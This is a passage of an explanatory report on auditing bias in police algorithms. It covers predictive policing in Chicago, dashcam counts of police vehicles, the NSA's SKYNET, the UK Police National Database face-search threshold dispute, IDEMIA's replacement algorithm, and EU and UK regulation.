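A simulation only shows how a model behaves, so the team also checked the crime and arrest records. From February to the summer, crime rose by similar percentages in rich and poor parts of Chicago, but arrests per crime rose in the richer areas and fell in the poorer ones. This result is more convincing because it does not depend on the forecasting model, although summer differs from winter in other ways too.

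To limit the influence of patrols on their data, the researchers used only serious violent crimes and events that officers had not initiated, though this could not remove every bias, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Watching the Watchers*. They also had no data on where the police were, so they could only infer the movement of resources. They did not model arrests for the study's seven other cities. The evidence there is that, after a simulated rise in crime, the model predicted fewer reported crimes in poorer areas, which is a much less direct sign of unequal enforcement.

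People have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of analysis. An earlier version, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2019), found signs of the same bias but also presented its simulations as support for controversial proactive policing. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 researchers, officials and members of community organisations, mostly from the Chicago area. Some wanted to use the evidence of bias to distribute patrols more fairly, while others saw it as a reason to reject predictive policing. In *The promises and perils of crime prediction* (2022), Papachristos warned that people could misuse such findings and do more harm than good.

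The disagreement is partly about how to interpret arrest rates. A low arrest rate per reported crime in poor neighbourhoods suggests that victims there get too little help. Police may also stop residents there too often for minor offences, which this comparison would not detect.

### Counting police cars

Data on where officers go would help separate crime from police attention, but American police forces rarely publish it. In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) collected their own by training a neural network to recognise police vehicles and running it on 24.8 million images from the dashboard cameras of rideshare drivers in New York City. The network detected police vehicles in 233,596 images.

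For each group g, they estimated the chance of seeing a police vehicle on a street in one's home area:

$$P(\text{police} \mid g) = \sum_c P(c \mid g)\,P(\text{police} \mid c)$$

Each c is a small census area. P(c | g) is the share of the group that lives there, and P(police | c) is the share of images from the area that contain a police vehicle, corrected for the network's mistakes. The team checked that the network worked about equally well in areas with different racial make-ups and incomes. The table gives the results for residential zones.

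| Residents | Police presence compared with the city average |
| --- | --- |
| Black | 1.08 |
| Hispanic | 1.08 |
| White | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.81 |
| Areas in the lowest quarter by income | 1.19 |
| Areas in the highest quarter by income | 0.91 |

Black residents had about 14% more police vehicles around them than white residents did. Commercial zones had almost twice the city average, and some of the most heavily policed places were very wealthy.

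Figures like these could help with the two districts from the start of this section. If B had twice as many patrols as A, B's 40 recorded offenders and A's 20 would be the same number per patrol, and an auditor would have good reason to doubt that B had more crime. But the auditor could not tell from patrol data whether B's residents were more willing to call the police.

Franchi and colleagues could not count officers on foot or unmarked cars. Their main results come from streets that rideshare drivers happened to use in the autumn of 2020, during the pandemic. They chose not to adjust for crime or other differences between areas, so the results measure how much policing people were exposed to but not whether it was justified.

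### Labels for suspicious behaviour

In video systems that flag suspicious behaviour, the bias can come from the people who label the training clips. Suppose annotators mark standing on a corner as suspicious in 30% of clips that show group B and 10% of clips that show group A, although the behaviour is the same. A network that reproduces these labels will flag group B three times as often, but it will still get a high score on test clips that the same annotators labelled.

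In the investigation *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* (about 2020), Kayser-Bril counted at least 11 local police forces in Europe that analysed camera footage automatically. Some systems looked for theft, assault or groups that seemed aggressive. None of the suppliers or cities that Kayser-Bril contacted had audited whether the output was the same for all citizens.

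One supplier, BriefCam, replied that its software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. The research institute behind the system in Mannheim, Germany, said much the same about its software, which analyses movements using three-dimensional models of the body. Leaving out skin tone prevents one kind of error. But if annotators consider a way of standing or greeting friends suspicious, and it is more common in one group, a model of body movements can learn to flag that group more often.

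Weapon detection should be easier to check, because an object either is a gun or isn't. Kayser-Bril describes a test in which Google Vision, a general image labelling service, labelled a thermometer a "tool" in a light-skinned hand and a "gun" in a dark-skinned one. Google has since changed the system. The test is a useful warning, but a few pictures of one object are not enough to estimate an error rate for each group.

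A proper test could use staged scenes instead of police records. Actors from different groups could follow the same script in front of the same camera, some carrying phones or umbrellas and others replica guns. The tester would know what everyone did and could count false alerts by group. The tester could also compare how the system treats identical actions by members of different groups, even if people disagreed about whether those actions were suspicious.

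Such results are hard to find. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) write that British police forces have guidance to check AI tools for racial differences but little help on how to do it, and that they rarely carry out or publish such evaluations. Ahsan and Wallace's language-model experiment with hospital notes comes close to threat assessment, but they did not measure error rates for each group.

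### SKYNET and the shortage of confirmed cases

Intelligence agencies look for people who are much rarer than burglars. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), analysed mobile phone data for patterns that might identify al-Qaeda couriers, such as somebody swapping SIM cards in the same phone. One of its methods was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the data. A person would struggle to follow hundreds of trees at once, even though a random forest is not a neural network.

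The NSA had very few confirmed couriers to train its model on. The agency had already found these people, so the model would tend to flag others who used their phones similarly. With so few cases, nobody can compare how often the model misses couriers from different groups. If a test includes two known couriers from one group, missing one gives a miss rate of 50%, but two cases are too few to estimate the true rate.

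One figure for SKYNET's false positive rate is 0.008%. At that rate, the system would flag 4,000 innocent people among 50 million phone users. If 100 of those users were couriers and the system found half of them, only about 1% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

Because couriers are so rare, the share of a group that the system flags is almost the same as the group's false positive rate. An auditor with access to the scores could therefore compare false positive rates across regions, ethnic groups or occupations without knowing who the couriers were. This would not work in the two-district example, where one person in ten is an offender.

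Occupation would be worth including among the attributes tested for bias. SKYNET gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and wrongly identified him as a member of al-Qaeda. A journalist who reports on militants may travel to the same places as a courier and call some of the same people.

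## Does finding a bias lead to its removal?

A test can expose a bias that nobody then fixes. The software behind Britain's Police National Database is a well-documented case, because the test results were published and journalists obtained internal police papers.

### From the first warning to publication

Wilding and Boffey date the database's face search to 2014, a year later than the Home Office does. The system got a new search algorithm in 2021. In Home Office tests the following year, it returned seven times as many correct matches as before. It also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups, but the police kept using it.

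In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's forces, ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the next month. In its documents, the council accepted that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but described the search as "a once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit.

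In spring 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The public found out about the bias in December 2025, 15 months after the police chiefs. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about it only a week earlier. It called this "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity so it could decide what to do next. Four leads of the APCC, the association of the commissioners who oversee local police forces, complained in a statement that officials had known of the failures for some time without telling the communities affected (APCC, 2025).

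The Home Office and the police have a reasonable case too. The Home Office itself commissioned the test, bought a replacement algorithm and asked the inspectorate to investigate. The police reissued their training and guidance. Both point out that officers have always had to check every match. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a force can report a wrongful arrest only if it discovers the mistake. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The commissioners accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design". A year later, the inspectorate found that some officers had relied too heavily on matches.

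Upgrading the software may also have been a quicker remedy for the police. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was already available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced the bias. The laboratory could have checked the supplier's own claim by running the newer version on the same photographs.

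### How many leads did the police lose?

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches that give an investigator somebody to look into. But a possible match may be the wrong person. The share of searches that return one depends on the true and false positive identification rates (TPIR and FPIR):

$$\text{share with a possible match} = m \times \text{TPIR} + (1-m) \times \text{FPIR}$$

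Here m is the share of searches for people who are in the database. The police have not published m, and the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The table gives two invented cases that both fit the published fall.

| | Good pictures, few people in the database | Poor pictures, many people in the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for people in the database (m) | 15% | 55% |
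| TPIR before and after | 100%, 92% | 96%, 25% |
| FPIR before and after | 48%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Searches with a possible match, before and after | 56%, 14% | 56%, 14% |
| True matches lost per 100 searches | 1 | 39 |
| False matches avoided per 100 searches | 41 | 3 |

In the first case, the police lost almost nothing of value. In the second, the higher threshold removed most of the true matches, and the police were right to complain.

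Only about 2% of the retrospective searches in the Scottish review produced a confirmed match or lead, which suggests that many of the results lost to a high threshold were wrong or useless. But street footage is much lower in quality than the laboratory's photographs, so the police would probably also have lost some true matches.

The police could have settled this by checking a few hundred results that scored between the two thresholds to see how many showed the right person. The figures Wilding and Boffey obtained count only possible matches, so we can't tell from them how many criminals the police would have missed.

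### Is a higher threshold a cure?

The table uses the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec software to compare the gains and losses at each step. It assumes 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. The last column covers 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database.

| Change in threshold | True matches lost | False matches avoided | False matches avoided, Black women |
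| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 3 | 195 | 331 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 5 | 104 | 286 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 16 | 25 | 87 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 55 | 2 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 loses 8 true matches and avoids 299 false ones, so a threshold of 0.70 is hard to defend. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 loses 55 true matches to avoid 2 false ones, and a force could reasonably object to that. With poor pictures, each step would probably lose more true matches than the table shows. Outsiders don't know which thresholds the chiefs' council chose between, so they can't tell whether the improvement it rejected would have lost few true matches or many.

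Even a well-chosen threshold leaves the network as it was, so it limits the harm from false matches without curing the bias.

Another option is to adjust the scores. Geradts tested a method that compares each probe image with a separate set of 600 faces of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. It then rescales the original score s using their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

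Suppose two probe images each score 0.70 against a stored photograph. The first image's 100 highest scores average 0.50 and the second's average 0.30, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting the average from 0.70 and dividing by the standard deviation gives new scores of 4 and 8. The first face resembles many strangers, so its 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's race, and it uses only scores, so an operator could apply it without access to the network's weights.

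On real faces degraded to CCTV quality, this method cut the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest group's from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. On simulated video, it also reduced missed matches from 53% to 30%. However, it slightly widened the gap between women and men on one collection of real faces. That is a serious drawback for a system whose worst results are for Black women, so the police would have to test the method on their own software before using it.

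### Who should weigh lost leads against unequal errors?

Lost leads and false matches affect different people. An investigator notices a lost lead at once, but someone who comes under suspicion because of a false match may never learn why. Police chiefs who set the threshold will therefore hear a lot about lost leads and very little about false matches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police could reply that a missed rapist is more than an inconvenience and that victims have rights too. A laboratory can count both kinds of error, but it can't determine how many false suspicions one solved crime justifies. The answer may depend on the crime, since a force could accept more false matches in a murder inquiry than in a search for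 a shoplifter.

The police are experts on the value of a lead, but they benefit from extra leads and suffer little of the harm from false ones. This is a good reason for somebody outside policing to set the limits. The commissioners made a similar argument when they wrote that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework". Under the plan for the replacement system, the initial settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence. But the Home Office says the police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy", so the next dispute over lost leads could end in the same way.

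British equality law requires police forces to try to find out whether their software is biased, but it does not specify which threshold to use once they know. The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality in their work. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to establish whether its live face recognition software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not accept a supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse.

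### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's long-term solution is a new algorithm from the French company IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches as the Cognitec test. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. With the threshold anywhere between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no false matches.

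The table compares the two products at lower thresholds, where both make mistakes and their overall FPIRs are similar. The figures are percentages.

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | IDEMIA at 2,212 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| White | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Asian | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Black | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 3.8 |

The IDEMIA algorithm's false matches are spread much more evenly, and the remaining differences at this setting were not statistically significant. The improvement therefore comes from the algorithm as well as the threshold.

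Some differences appear at extremely high thresholds, which police would have little reason to use. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 95.2% of the white volunteers and 92.5% of the Black volunteers.

Police forces might have a reason to set the threshold too low. The test photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory warned that the threshold might need tuning for different kinds of picture. If forces respond to blurred street footage by lowering it to 2,010, they will be using a setting at which 5% of the laboratory's searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match, as did 9.1% of such searches for Black women.

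The real database is also about 100 times larger than the laboratory's. In the test, the FPIR fell roughly tenfold for every 480 points added to the threshold. If that trend continues and the FPIR grows in proportion to the number of photographs, a threshold of 3,500 would give an FPIR of about 0.4% with 19 million photographs. This rough extrapolation suggests that false matches would be rare but would still occur, and the police would still need to check how they were distributed.

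The laboratory concluded that the new algorithm was equitable on these photographs at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. The Home Office describes the algorithm more broadly, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be operational in 2026. By November 2026, it said forces could start rolling it out in 2027. At 25,000 searches a month, the police will have run well over 600,000 searches with the existing algorithm between the warning to chiefs in September 2024 and the start of 2027.

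### What an auditor can learn from outputs alone

Lack of access to the network's weights did not cause the delay in fixing the Police National Database. The laboratory found the bias by running searches and tested the replacement the same way. IDEMIA supplied a script that processed the photographs and ran the searches, so the laboratory did not have to inspect the network. Each further kind of access lets testers answer different questions.

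| Access | What an auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match results and scores | Error rates by group at any threshold, and the effect of editing a picture | Why the errors differ, and how the system treats groups missing from the test |
| Embeddings | Which faces the network treats as alike, and some of the features it has learned | How it came to learn them |
| Weights | Results of gradient and concept tests, and the effect of changing part of the network | Which training pictures were responsible |
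| Training data, with the weights | Missing groups, wrong labels, and the likely influence of particular pictures | How the police use the product |
| Search records and settings | Whom the police search for, and what they do with the results | Whether the network's errors differ between groups |

An auditor who only has to decide whether a police force should buy a face matcher can rely mostly on the matcher's scores. An engineer who has to repair the bias will usually need more than scores. Outputs alone are less informative for systems that produce threat scores, because there is often no correct answer to check those scores against.

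An output test can mislead if the auditor knows nothing about the training data. Geradts excluded one open-source system from a test on Racial Faces in the Wild because its training data included people from the test, and a network may do unusually well on faces it was trained on. Geradts could spot the overlap because the training source was public, but a police force usually can't make this check on a commercial product.

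IDEMIA Public Security's *Use of FRT* (2025) says that extensive datasets are essential for training algorithms to recognise faces and minimise bias. The claim is plausible, but a customer needs details of the training data to know how well it represents the people in their own database. Testing the algorithm on those people's photographs would be better evidence of bias.

The auditor must also test the version in use. A good NIST result for Cognitec's latest software would have been weak evidence about the older version in the Police National Database. Vendors choose whether to submit software to NIST, and police forces don't have to install the version NIST tested. A useful legal duty would require a test of the version and threshold in use, and a new test when either changes.

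Testing need not be a huge burden. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, British police mainly buy face recognition software from three companies: NEC, Cognitec and IDEMIA. One laboratory could test each product on behalf of every force, although forces would still have to check how their own cameras and watchlists affect the results.

### What the EU will require

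The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, and AI that police use to evaluate evidence. Article 10 requires suppliers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and to take suitable steps against it. The data must also be as representative as possible of the people on whom customers will use the system.

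Under Article 27, public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The assessment can cover how police choose targets and check matches, which a laboratory test leaves out. But police forces write their own assessments and could do so carelessly.

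Article 26 of the Act also requires an organisation that has reason to believe a high-risk system threatens people's fundamental rights to tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay, and to stop using the system. In a case like the Police National Database, this rule would have given the regulator a much earlier warning. Police might still argue that human checks had reduced the risk enough to keep using the system.

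Regulators will have the right to see a high-risk system's training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. Suppliers of most police risk tools can assess their own compliance without independent testing, and suppliers of biometric systems can often do the same if they follow approved European standards.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the uses listed in the Act, including police uses, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's separate restrictions on live face recognition by police have applied since February 2025. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt, so an EU intelligence agency could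 run its own version of SKYNET without having to meet any of these duties.

Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned Britain not to copy the Act, calling its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The safeguards are vague because they use the terms "possible bias" and "sufficiently representative" without specifying how large a difference in false matches is acceptable from a supplier. Technical standards could set numerical limits for that difference.

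### Using sensitive data to find bias

An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing who belongs to which group, yet European privacy law gives special protection to information about racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act makes an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. They can use it only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to it, record why they need it, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer have grounds to keep it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

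The condition about artificial data could cause arguments, but suppliers have a good case for using real faces because the measured size of the bias in Geradts's experiments depended on the image generator. Guessing people's groups from their photographs, instead of recording the groups, is unreliable. Geradts tried it on another collection of real faces and gave up because the classifier was right only 54% of the time.

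The National Physical Laboratory avoided much of this difficulty by using volunteers who described their own ethnicity and consented to further tests for police purposes. That works well for a few hundred people, but finding a bias that affects a small group would take many more volunteers or access to existing records.

### Britain's plan for compulsory testing

Britain has no equivalent law yet. Big Brother Watch complained in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police and companies had spread the technology without specific legislation. The Home Office says legal requirements already exist but accepts they form a "vast patchwork system".

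The inspectorate reviews how police forces use face searches, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, audits how they handle personal information, but neither sets the threshold for the national database. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes its audit of retrospective searches in Leicestershire and its follow-up of the accuracy and bias concerns in Essex.

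On 4 November 2026, the government announced that any technology used by law enforcement would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes a single oversight body, which would take over and expand the work of existing ones. It would monitor compliance and enforce standards, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. A statutory code of practice would set detailed rules for the police.

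These are still proposals. As of 17 November, the government had not put the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether each use was effective and acceptable, how technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

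Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argues that bans and moratoria would deprive police of useful tools and prevent them from gathering the evidence that good rules require. Experience with the Police National Database partly supports this view, because only real use revealed how sharply a higher threshold reduced possible matches. But the laboratory found the bias using volunteers and stored photographs, and it could have done so before any force ran a search.

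Compulsory testing would help most with products that nobody has tested independently. It would not have been enough for the Police National Database, because the police already had an independent test result when they restored the lower threshold. The new law would also need to require prompt publication of test results and give the watchdog a say over the threshold. The government has not yet published enough detail to show whether the law will do either.
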